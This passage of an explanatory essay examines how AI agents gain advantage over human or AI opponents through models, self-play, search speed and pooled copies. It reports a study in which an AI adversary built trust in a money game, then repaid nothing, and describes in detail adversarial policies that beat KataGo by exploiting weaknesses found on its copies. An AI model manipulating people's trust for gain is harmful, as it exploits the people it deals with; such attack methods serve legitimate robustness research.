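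In a second experiment, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary set the order of the symbols using only a model of people in general, without seeing any of the individual's responses. This had a small effect. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order.

The third experiment was closer to a repeated contest. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid a lot at first, repaid much less once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random.

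In these experiments the adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, and the imitation network had not been trained on how people behave when someone is trying to manipulate them. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push people into situations absent from the original data, where the model's predictions are poor. They suggest collecting new data in those situations and retraining, which requires more samples from real people.

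### Self-play and how to count it

An agent that knows the rules of a game can practise against itself without first learning a model of the game. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess this way in roughly 40 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 11,000 years to play that many.

People disagree about how to measure AlphaZero's sample efficiency. If its games against itself count as samples, it is far less sample-efficient than any grandmaster. But it studied no human games and needed no outside opponent, so if only outside data counts, it reached superhuman strength from zero samples and its sample efficiency is unlimited.

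The full count is useful for estimating the cost of training. It is also better for comparing AlphaZero's learning algorithm with the brain's, because much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its 40 million self-play games. A person can also play through games mentally, but has time for very few. Against a live opponent, the outside count matters, because the opponent can withhold only real rounds, not simulated ones.

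But an agent with no samples of an opponent's play has no information about that opponent. AlphaZero doesn't need it because strong chess moves work against any opponent who makes mistakes. In the guessing game, a program that learned equilibrium play through self-play would gain nothing from the human's 60% habit, even after 40 million practice rounds.

Poker falls between these cases. A player has to bluff unpredictably, as in the guessing game, but many bad decisions lose money against an equilibrium strategy. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, relied on this to defeat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how it prepared.

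The full game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to go through even once. Libratus therefore started with a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes. It played this version against itself and kept a running total for each action, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It chose actions with high regret more often, and its average strategy gradually approached equilibrium. During a match, it computed more detailed strategies for the later parts of each hand.

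If an opponent bet an amount early in a hand that was missing from the simplified game, Libratus treated it as the nearest amount in that game. The professionals could exploit this weakness by looking for bet sizes where the rounding caused errors. At the end of each day, Libratus selected sizes that they had used often and that were far from any already included, and calculated responses overnight. It added the finished responses to its strategy in the morning.

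Libratus used its opponents' play to decide where to focus its computation, then computed how to respond. It therefore didn't need thousands of hands at each new bet size to learn a response by trial and error. It also didn't try to learn whether a particular player folded too often. Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, it "did not perform opponent exploitation", because a program that exploits others becomes exploitable itself. The exception was a riskier kind of response that assumed an opponent always used a certain bet size. Libratus played it only if the opponent used that size most of the time.

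The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus beat each of its four opponents individually and won overall by 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts Libratus's final lead at $1,766,250 in chips.

### Practising against a copy of the opponent

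Self-play prepares a program mainly for opponents who play as it does. The Go program KataGo had become much stronger than any human through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) practised against KataGo and found a way to beat it.

KataGo is publicly available, so the researchers could run as many copies as they liked. They could give its network any position and see which move it rated highest, though they did not use its weights directly. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed version of KataGo, and the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the finished program, so training started against earlier, weaker versions.

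The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, it won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. More search therefore reduced KataGo's losses but did not prevent them. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation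 used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Its whole advantage comes from knowing KataGo's weakness, which it learned without playing any games against a copy that someone else controlled. The same method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

Human experts can carry out the ring attack without a computer's help, and they consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. Wang and colleagues used a great deal of computation to find the weakness in advance, so a player can learn the attack and use it at ordinary human speed, without needing a long series of games.

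KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained the adversary further against the new versions. It won 65% of games against a version from December 2023 that examined 4,096 positions per move, and a later adversary won 56% against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536. The defence made the attack less reliable, but researchers could still copy each new version as easily as the last.

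### How exposed an opponent is

Computation can replace samples of anything that an agent can simulate. An opponent is therefore exposed to the extent that the other side can copy it or model it. The guessing game shows what each degree of access is worth:

- An AI that knows only the rules has to learn the human's favoured side during play. As calculated earlier, this costs it 5 in total on average.
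- An AI with a model of people in general might know that nine out of ten favour heads. It would guess heads from the start and switch only when tails led by six. This costs about 0.5 against a person who favours heads and 16 against one who favours tails, or about 2.1 on average.
- An AI with a perfect copy of the human could play thousands of rounds against it beforehand. It would know the favoured side from the first real round and lose nothing.

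A copy of an opponent is useful only while it resembles the opponent. KataGo's weights were fixed, so a weakness found by practising against a copy was still there in the real game. A person who learns from each round or changes habits gradually makes a model of them inaccurate, and the agent needs new samples to correct it.

A human may be better protected than a much faster AI against attackers who practice on copies of their target, because nobody can copy a person. Anyone with the hardware can run a thousand copies of an AI overnight if its weights are public. If the developer keeps the weights private and limits how often outsiders can query the AI, attackers have to collect samples at the pace the developer allows.

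## Thinking faster between moves

Between rounds, an agent can run one long line of thought or many short ones in parallel. Adding chips lets it run more short lines, but does much less to speed up a single line, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

### Why more chips don't speed up one answer

For each token that a language model writes, the chips work through the model's layers in order, and a large model may have about a hundred layers. The chips can't start on the next token until they have finished the last layer.

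Much of the time goes into moving data. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) explains that GPUs, which run most AI models, keep a model's weights in separate memory and have to fetch them again for every token. One fetch can serve many conversations, so running more conversations at once gets more tokens from the same chips but slows each conversation down. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, compare this to choosing between a bus and a Ferrari.

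An operator can also split the model across more GPUs, so that each has less to calculate. But the GPUs then have to synchronise after every layer, which takes longer the more GPUs there are. Beyond some point, adding GPUs slows the answer down.

Processing a prompt is easier to speed up than generating an answer, because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start and chips can process them in parallel. Cerebras and Nvidia now divide the work, with Nvidia's GPUs processing the prompt and Cerebras's chips generating the answer. An agent in a repeated contest can therefore reread the record of past rounds quickly, but needs more time to reason about it.

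### Clock rates and the speed of thought

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, argues that comparing a GPU's clock speed with the firing rate of brain cells is misleading because a single clock tick accomplishes very little. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, and people sometimes conclude from this that AI must think millions of times faster than humans.

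The basic operation in a language model is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. On the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, even the smallest such multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer has to do 200 of them in order, so each token takes

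200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

That is 50 tokens a second, or perhaps 20 words a second by the post's estimate, compared with one word a second for a person typing quickly. By that measure the AI is 20 times faster, not millions of times, though people may well think faster than they type.

The 20 milliseconds came from using the chip efficiently, not from a physical limit. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds. An operator willing to waste most of the chip's capacity could therefore generate about 1,100 tokens a second.

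One commenter suggested giving every connection in a model its own circuit, which might make the model a million times faster than a brain. The author replied that signals would take too long to cross such a large device, and that the layers would still have to run in order.

### Measured speeds in 2026

The fastest services now come close to that 1,100. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that hold a model's weights beside the circuits that use them. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured one large open model, Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second on these chips. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median.

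| Model | Service | Tokens a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | about 40 | Xie and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fast mode, at six times the price | over 100, later about 70 | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Standard, earlier reading | 54 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Standard, later reading | 71 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fastest GPU provider | about 146 | VentureBeat |
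| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | VentureBeat |

The standard services still run at about 50 tokens a second, the same as the old estimate, although GPUs have improved. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 system has 20 times the throughput of the H100 when each user gets 40 tokens a second. Operators have used most of that gain to serve more users and larger models.

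The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Cerebras, which sells the chips. Cerebras also reports that Sol finished whole tasks 5.6 times faster than on the standard service in a sample of professional work, and 6.9 times faster on exam questions, where nearly all the time goes into generating text. It advertises up to twice the speed per chip for its next system.

The hypothetical agent that thinks a thousand times faster than an ordinary one would have to generate 50,000 tokens a second, about 50 times the highest speed in the table.

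Current models use their speed to think before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds before the first word of the answer. At 71 tokens a second, that is enough for about 15,000 tokens of reasoning. At 750 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take 20 seconds, but a person who plays every 8,640 seconds wouldn't notice the difference.

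### What extra thinking time buys

Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling a program's thinking time raises its rating by roughly 50 to 70 points, and by less when it already has plenty of time. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points gives an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. At 60 points per doubling, a program with twice the time scores about 59% against an identical opponent. With 15 times the time, or nearly four doublings, it leads by about 230 points and scores 79%. The advantage is large, but each further gain of 60 points takes twice as much time as the last.

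Extra thinking time can also make up for weaker play. According to one comment on the clock-rate post, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 were rated 2,400 to 2,500 points, when the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had about 2,800. If each doubling of thinking time adds 60 points, such a program would have needed about 60 times as long per move to match him. It did far more arithmetic per second than Kasparov, but for the purposes of a contest it was slower because it needed more time to play as well.

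*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* reports a similar pattern in the board game Hex, using results from Villalobos and Atkinson. Programs played better when they examined more positions per move, however much training they had, and only those that searched during games played perfectly. But search can't fully correct a program's mistaken judgement of a position, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Longer reasoning usually helps language models too, up to a point. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model answered difficult science questions more accurately the longer it reasoned, until its context window was full.

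Other experiments found that accuracy eventually falls as models think longer. The University of Maryland's *Why 'Thinking More' Isn't Always Making Generative AI Smarter* describes 2025 work by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, who used prompts such as "wait" to make models keep thinking. The answers improved for a while, then became more variable and less accurate. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the models instead ran several independent lines of reasoning.

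Muennighoff and colleagues had also lengthened the reasoning by inserting "Wait", so the method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The two groups may have stopped at different points on the same curve of accuracy against reasoning length. A model that has already found the right answer can only keep it or lose it by thinking further. Models that learn in training when to stop should lose fewer right answers this way, but the experiments with "Wait" don't test that.

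Long reasoning also fills the context window with abandoned ideas, which can distract the model. At 750 tokens a second, a model would fill a window of a million tokens, the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in 22 minutes. If a person plays ten rounds a day, the model has 144 minutes per round, so it would have to condense its notes several times to use all that time.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

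Rule 110 is a simple system in which nobody knows how to skip ahead. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces a new row at every step. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, with nothing but zeros outside the part shown, the first steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
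| 0 | 000001 |
| 1 | 000011 |
| 2 | 000111 |
| 3 | 001101 |
| 4 | 011111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

With one worker per cell, a team can fill in a whole row at once. But it can't start row 1,000 until it finishes row 999, so adding more workers doesn't make it finish sooner.

The team could try to jump ahead with a table prepared in advance. A cell's value k steps from now depends on 2k + 1 cells in the current row, so the table needs 2^(2k + 1) entries. Jumping ten steps takes about two million entries, which is easy to store, but jumping 100 steps takes more than 10^60. Replacing sequential steps with parallel work usually runs into this problem, because each additional step saved multiplies the amount of parallel work.

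*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* defines a problem as parallel if circuits can solve it at size N with a width that grows no faster than a power of N and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N, and as inherently serial otherwise. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so a parallel shortcut for it would also work for every problem that computers can solve in reasonable time. Most theorists believe that no such shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it.

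A language model has a fixed number of layers, so its calculation for each token has a fixed depth. It gains depth by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The paper proves that, for answers of a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could also solve, even though it starts with noise and refines the whole answer over many passes, one after another.

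Depth also matters in learned skills. In one simulated walking task that the paper cites, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

### When many short lines of thought can't replace a long one

The simplest way to use many short attempts at a question is to take a majority vote. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If each attempt has only a 50% chance, voting doesn't improve on it.

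*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which short attempts are that bad. Suppose a building has two separate corridors, each a chain of 100 rooms. An agent stands in the end room of one corridor and has to say which of two exits is at the other end. It has a list of which rooms share a door, but the rooms are numbered at random and the list is in random order.

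The researchers count looking up one room's neighbours as one step of reasoning. An agent that follows the doors from its own room finds the exit in 99 steps. They prove that an agent limited to 49 steps is right exactly half the time, whatever method it uses. A vote among a thousand such agents would also be right half the time, despite using 49,000 steps in total.

In a harder version, the route passes through several junctions with a short path, a long path and a dead end. The researchers trained one small model on examples of the shortest route and another on examples of searching, including wrong turns. The first model couldn't tell the paths apart at a junction, so it had to guess. With five junctions, its chance of guessing the whole route was about 1 in 768. It would need roughly 2,300 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and each additional junction multiplies that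 number by four. The model that had learned to search solved the problem in one attempt.

Qwen3-32B and two other language models needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did better than chance on a similar problem. Once they had enough tokens to work through it, extra attempts began to help, and eventually helped more than using the same computation for longer reasoning.

Experiments on more ordinary tasks also mostly favour longer reasoning over voting, but by smaller margins. *L1* (2025) finds that voting almost always does worse on mathematics problems when both approaches use the same total number of tokens, though voting raised accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests models on tasks with many consecutive steps. Voting barely helped Gemma3 on these tasks, and step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens helped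 it much more. The paper notes that voting has been much more competitive in other studies of mathematics and common-sense questions.

The result about corridors applies only to agents that work alone and then vote. Agents that share notes can solve the problem quickly. Suppose each room has its own agent, who starts out knowing the next room in each direction. In each exchange, every agent asks the agents in the farthest rooms it knows about what they know, so it learns which rooms are two doors away, then four, then eight. After seven exchanges, the agent at one end of the corridor knows what lies at the other. The corridor problem is therefore not inherently serial, unlike predicting Rule 110.

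### Dividing one answer among several workers

Some developers train models to find the parts of a problem that can run side by side. In Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, a model begins reasoning alone, then assigns subtasks to three copies of itself. When all three have finished, it reads their work and continues. The time this takes depends on the longest path, the largest number of tokens that have to follow one another:

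longest path = opening + longest worker + conclusion

For example, the model might write an opening of 2,000 tokens and a conclusion of 1,000, while its workers write 3,000, 2,500 and 1,500. The total is 10,000 tokens, but the longest path is 6,000.

Mahankali and colleagues used a small model of 1.5 billion parameters and shortened the longest path by 35 to 40% on several mathematics tests while keeping accuracy about the same. They measured path length as a stand-in for waiting time. The reduction on one competition was 37.4%, which would make the answer about 1.6 times as fast if waiting time is proportional to path length.

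If the total work stayed the same and the three workers shared their part equally, that reduction means about 56% of the reasoning could be divided. Under Amdahl's law, even unlimited workers would then produce the answer only 2.3 times as fast, because the other 44% would still run in order. Cerebras's chips gave a larger speed-up than that without changing how the model reasons.

Models don't readily learn to divide their work. Training on examples of the new format made Mahankali and colleagues' model less accurate, and restoring its accuracy took several stages of trial-and-error training. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) reviews similar projects, one of which Lian helped lead. Rewarding a model for starting more workers can lead it to start useless ones. In one project, a reward for using parallel structure raised the share of answers that used it from 13.6% to 63%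 but had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers removed the reward, the model went back to reasoning in sequence.

These methods divide a single answer. Larger projects with many agents raise further questions about sharing what each one learns.

### What serial speed is worth in a contest

Serial speed helps when an agent knows the rules and can calculate a better move from them. In chess, both players see the whole position, so a player who thinks for longer can find consequences that the other misses, even without learning anything about the opponent. Longer thinking can also help an agent prepare a poker strategy, or plan a route through an ARC-AGI-3 level once the rules are clear.

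Some calculations can be sped up as much by adding machines as by using a faster one. In the game with 100 coins, for example, a thousand machines could split the 40,000-year search through all the possible sets and finish in 40 years, as could one machine that was a thousand times faster.

In the original guessing game, neither form helps. A model writing 71 tokens a second has time for about 610,000 tokens between rounds, and one writing 750 has time for 6.5 million, but both need about 65 rounds.

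The extra time can even do harm. Suppose that after 20 rounds the faster agent tests a thousand complicated rules that have nothing to do with how the human chooses. Each rule has about a 0.6% chance of fitting at least 16 of the 20 choices by luck, so around six will. The human's real habit fits only 12 on average. An agent that picks the rule with the best fit will probably choose a false one, and will then predict the human's choices no better than chance.

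## Pooling experience across many copies

In the guessing game, copies of an agent can combine their samples perfectly. If 65 copies each play one round against people who all favour the same side, they can add up the heads and tails and learn as much as one copy does from 65 rounds. Most agents instead learn by adjusting the weights of a network, and for them each extra copy eventually adds less than the one before.

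### How copies combine what they learn

Copies of a network usually learn together in a repeating cycle:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy gathers its own experience, for example by playing a game against its own opponent.
3. From that experience, each copy calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected its results. This list of suggested changes is called a gradient.
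4. The copies average their gradients.
5. The training program changes the weights once, in the direction of the average, and sends the new weights to every copy.

The batch size is the number of samples that go into one update. The gradient from a single game is unreliable, because if a copy won by luck, its gradient will favour its bad moves too. Luck differs from copy to copy, so averaging the gradients cancels much of its effect and keeps the lessons the games have in common. A larger batch therefore gives a more reliable direction, and the program can safely take a longer step. But once the direction is clear, more copies barely improve it. The program still has to make its updates one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights from the last update.

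McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated where this limit lies. If the program always takes a step of the best length, then

progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across samples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the random error in the average is typically as large as the average itself, and the update makes half the maximum possible progress.

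The guessing game has a similar ratio. Suppose the AI counts each heads as +1 and each tails as −1. If the human chooses heads 60% of the time, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96, so the ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.2² = 24. If the human chooses heads 55% of the time, the ratio is 99. More copies can usefully look for a pattern at once when the pattern is fainter.

Over a whole training run, the formula becomes a tradeoff between updates and samples:

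updates = fewest possible updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

samples = fewest possible samples × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

The critical batch size is the minimum number of samples a task needs divided by the minimum number of updates. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum of each. For example, if a task needs at least 1,000 updates and at least a million samples, its critical batch size is 1,000, and training at that size takes 2,000 updates and two million samples.

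| Batch size | Updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Raising the batch size from 10 to 100 cuts the number of updates by a factor of nine and takes 9% more samples. Raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only 90 updates and takes 90 million more samples.

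McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from about 20 for a program that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers to over ten million for a team of agents playing the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is the batch size its developers used, so the critical size may be higher. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during training. At first, almost any sample points towards the same obvious improvements, so a few copies are enough. More copies help later, when the remaining improvements are subtler.

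### Newer measurements

A program can measure the noise scale during ordinary training, but it has proved an unreliable guide to the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly. They took language models at various stages of training, trained them for another two billion tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. As training progressed, that size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude.

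Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the noise scale with the critical batch size across 433 training runs in *OpenGNS*. The noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for programs that classify images and underestimate it for programs that generate text or images. Researchers define the critical batch size differently, some allowing 20% more work than the ideal and others 100%, but the errors went in the same direction under the common definitions.

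The way the critical batch size grows during training is still useful. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical size rose, which let them train a model with 43% fewer updates and get a slightly better result.

A model that learns by trial and error has to generate its own samples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on a test. They kept the hardware the same and varied the number of answers used in each update.

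| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

As the number of answers per update increased from 512 to 8,192, the number of updates fell from 200 to 15, while the total number of answers rose by only a fifth. Training got faster on the same chips because they generate answers more efficiently when they work on many at once. With more than 8,192 answers per update, the model needed 60% more answers and training took longer again. These figures are coarse because the researchers tested the model only at intervals.

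The gain also depended on taking longer steps with larger batches. When the researchers doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 but kept the step length the same, the model needed 67% more answers and took 17 hours.

Many developers make several updates from each batch because generating answers takes a lot of computation. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Clocks* that the limit came at a smaller batch size under these conditions. With eight updates per batch, a model learning from 4,096 answers at a time needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many answers in total as one learning from 512. The critical size fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000 as they raised the step length tenfold. Their explanation is that a larger batch covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps. The best direction changes along the way, so a long step loses more progress than several short ones.

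Going past the critical batch size wastes computing time in a laboratory and, in a contest, rounds against real opponents, which an agent may be unable to replace.

### Merging separate lives

In the usual training cycle, the copies merge after every batch. It is less clear whether they could still be merged well after a long time apart. Suppose a developer makes ten copies of a brain-like model that knows about as much as an eight-year-old. One copy spends an hour reading a book about trucks, another watches a baking programme for an hour, a third spends the hour building a sandcastle in a simulated world, and so on. Could the developer merge them into one mind that remembers all ten hours and is no worse than if it had lived them one after another?

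Machine learning already does something like pooling experience across copies, which is one reason to think it would work. A single batch of training text can contain recipes, legal judgments and computer code, and one update draws on all of them. AlphaZero learned within hours by playing a great many games in parallel, each at an ordinary speed. The fact that brains don't learn this way is only weak evidence against it, because no animal can split into ten and merge again, so natural selection would not have favoured a brain that could combine what the ten had learned.

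The main counterargument is that some lessons depend on earlier ones. A child has to learn multiplication before exponents, and exponents before advanced algebra. If three copies each study one of these subjects during the same hour, two of them will probably learn very little. The copies would learn more by studying subjects that don't build on each other and by merging often, so that each can soon use what the others have learned.

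Both sides of this argument can agree that parallel experience helps and still disagree about how much. If a brain-like AI needed 30 years of experience to become an expert, learning in parallel across copies might cut the time to 15 years, or to two. Current evidence is not enough to tell which.

Averaging gradients works because every copy calculates its gradient from the same weights. After an hour of separate learning, the copies have different weights, so a change that helps one may not help another. The developer could instead record all ten hours and train one model on the recordings, which takes only computation. With language models, a simpler option is for each copy to write notes for the others.

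In the guessing game, an AI can learn as much from recordings as from playing, because the human's choices don't depend on the AI's guesses. Recordings are less useful when the learner has to explore. Ten copies that enter the same unfamiliar game without communicating will tend to make the same early mistakes, and each will have to find the key before it can try the door. A single player with ten times as long would make those mistakes once and then get further into the game.

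### Searching for the best option together

In a simpler problem, theorists can calculate how much copies lose by searching separately. Suppose 1,000 copies want to find the best of 1,000 opening offers in a negotiation. The result of an offer varies between trials, and each offer has an average value between 0 and 1. Each trial takes one round with a person, and for now all the people respond alike.

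If 1,000 copies share every result immediately, they can act as a single searcher with 1,000 times as many trials per day. Without sharing, each copy takes as long as a lone searcher, and a majority vote at the end doesn't help much because each copy still needs about that many trials before its vote is worth counting.

Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a better method for copies that can share results only once, at the end:

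1. Each copy picks a random selection of the offers. With 1,000 copies and 1,000 offers, it picks about 190.
2. It spends half its trials finding the best offer in its selection.
3. It spends the other half measuring how good that offer is.
4. Each copy reports its favourite and the average result.
5. The copies discard any offer that 31 or fewer of them chose. From the rest, they take the one with the highest combined average.

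About 19% of the copies have the best offer in their selection, and on average at least 63 of the 1,000 will name it. That is usually enough to keep it on the list. With k copies, this method is about √k times as fast as a lone searcher, or 32 times for 1,000 copies. (All the speeds here leave out logarithmic factors, so they show how the gain grows rather than what a real system would achieve.)

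No method with a single exchange at the end can do much better in general. In the hardest case, one offer is slightly better than a close rival and the other 998 are worthless. With n offers, a lone searcher needs about n trials to find the two good ones, and the gap between them is so small that telling them apart takes about n more. Suppose each copy makes only a fraction f of n trials. Its chance of trying the best offer at all is about f, and if it finds it, it has at most f × n trials to spend on it. Together the k copies try the best offer at most about

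k × f × f × n

times. This has to be about n, so f has to be about 1/√k. With 1,000 copies, each has to do about a thirty-second of the lone searcher's work, although there are 1,000 of them.

With more exchanges, the copies can drop bad offers together and concentrate on the rest. In another method by Hillel and colleagues, every copy tests all the remaining offers equally. After each exchange, the copies discard the offers that are clearly behind, using a margin that halves each time. If the copies will accept any offer within ε of the best, they need about log₂(1/ε) exchanges to become k times as fast. For ε = 0.1, that is four or five exchanges.

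With a fixed number of exchanges R, the speed-up from k copies is ε^(2/R) × k. For 1,000 copies and ε = 0.1, the speed-up is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 with two exchanges and 0.316 × 1,000 = 316 with four. A stricter standard reduces the speed-up, so with ε = 0.01, four exchanges give only 100.

Hillel and colleagues left open whether a few extra exchanges could bring a gain that doesn't depend on ε. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) showed that they can if the copies know in advance how many trials they have. Its method has a speed-up of k^((R − 1)/R), where R is now the number of exchanges plus one.

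| Exchanges | Hillel and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | Hillel and colleagues, ε = 0.01 | Tao and colleagues, known deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 3 | 215 | 46 | 178 |
| 4 | 316 | 100 | 251 |

The table's figures are for copies that use the single-exchange method whenever it is faster, which is why the second exchange adds no speedup at ε = 0.01.

Tao and colleagues also proved that a nearly k-fold speed-up needs a number of exchanges that grows at least as fast as ln k ÷ ln ln k, and they gave a method that needs about ln k. For 1,000 copies these expressions come to about 4 and 7, though the proof establishes only the rate of growth. If the copies must instead continue until they reach a given level of confidence, the number of exchanges depends on how close the best two offers are. A known deadline can therefore save exchanges when the best two offers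 are nearly equal.

AI copies can often share results after every round, so a limit of one or four exchanges may not affect them. The limit does affect a developer that collects its copies' experience only when it trains the next version, or that has to keep customers' conversations separate. A human sales team that compares notes once a month has the same problem, so part of the copies' advantage over such a team comes from being able to share results more often.

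### Copies as workers

Even against a single opponent, copies can divide up the work of analysing past rounds and preparing a strategy. Economists often estimate the value of extra workers by raising their number to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.4, which is near the harsh end of the values people use, fifty times as many workers get the work done

50^0.4 = 4.8

times as fast. A thousand times as many would be about 16 times as fast. Making each worker fifty times faster would avoid this penalty, and could speed up the work by as much as fifty times if the workers never had to wait for anything else.

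The formula puts no limit on how much speed extra workers can add. At an exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of workers always makes them 32% faster, whether there are ten of them or ten million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, make it and test it, probably several times over.

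He identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. Each experiment has steps that must run in order, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to coordinate, because two teams that write the same paper make only one paper's worth of progress. A million AI researchers are therefore useful only if they can find a million different things to do and combine the results.

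Trammell expects AI workers to coordinate more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. But copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies are currently less varied than a human team, though developers may eventually make them more varied.

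In Trammell's account, the available tools limit how many workers can be useful at once, and better tools raise that limit. Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the number of workers, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply, or it may settle at a faster steady rate. Nobody has measured this well. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

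For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The researchers estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Applying the 0.4 penalty to the number of copies but not to their speed would give a speedup of about 30 × 3.9 = 117 times. Most of the researchers expected the main constraint to be the time needed to run experiments, which neither more workers nor faster ones can remove.

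The five people interviewed in March 2024 expected fairly rapid progress and are a small, unrepresentative sample. But their answers fit Trammell's argument better than they fit the simple formula.

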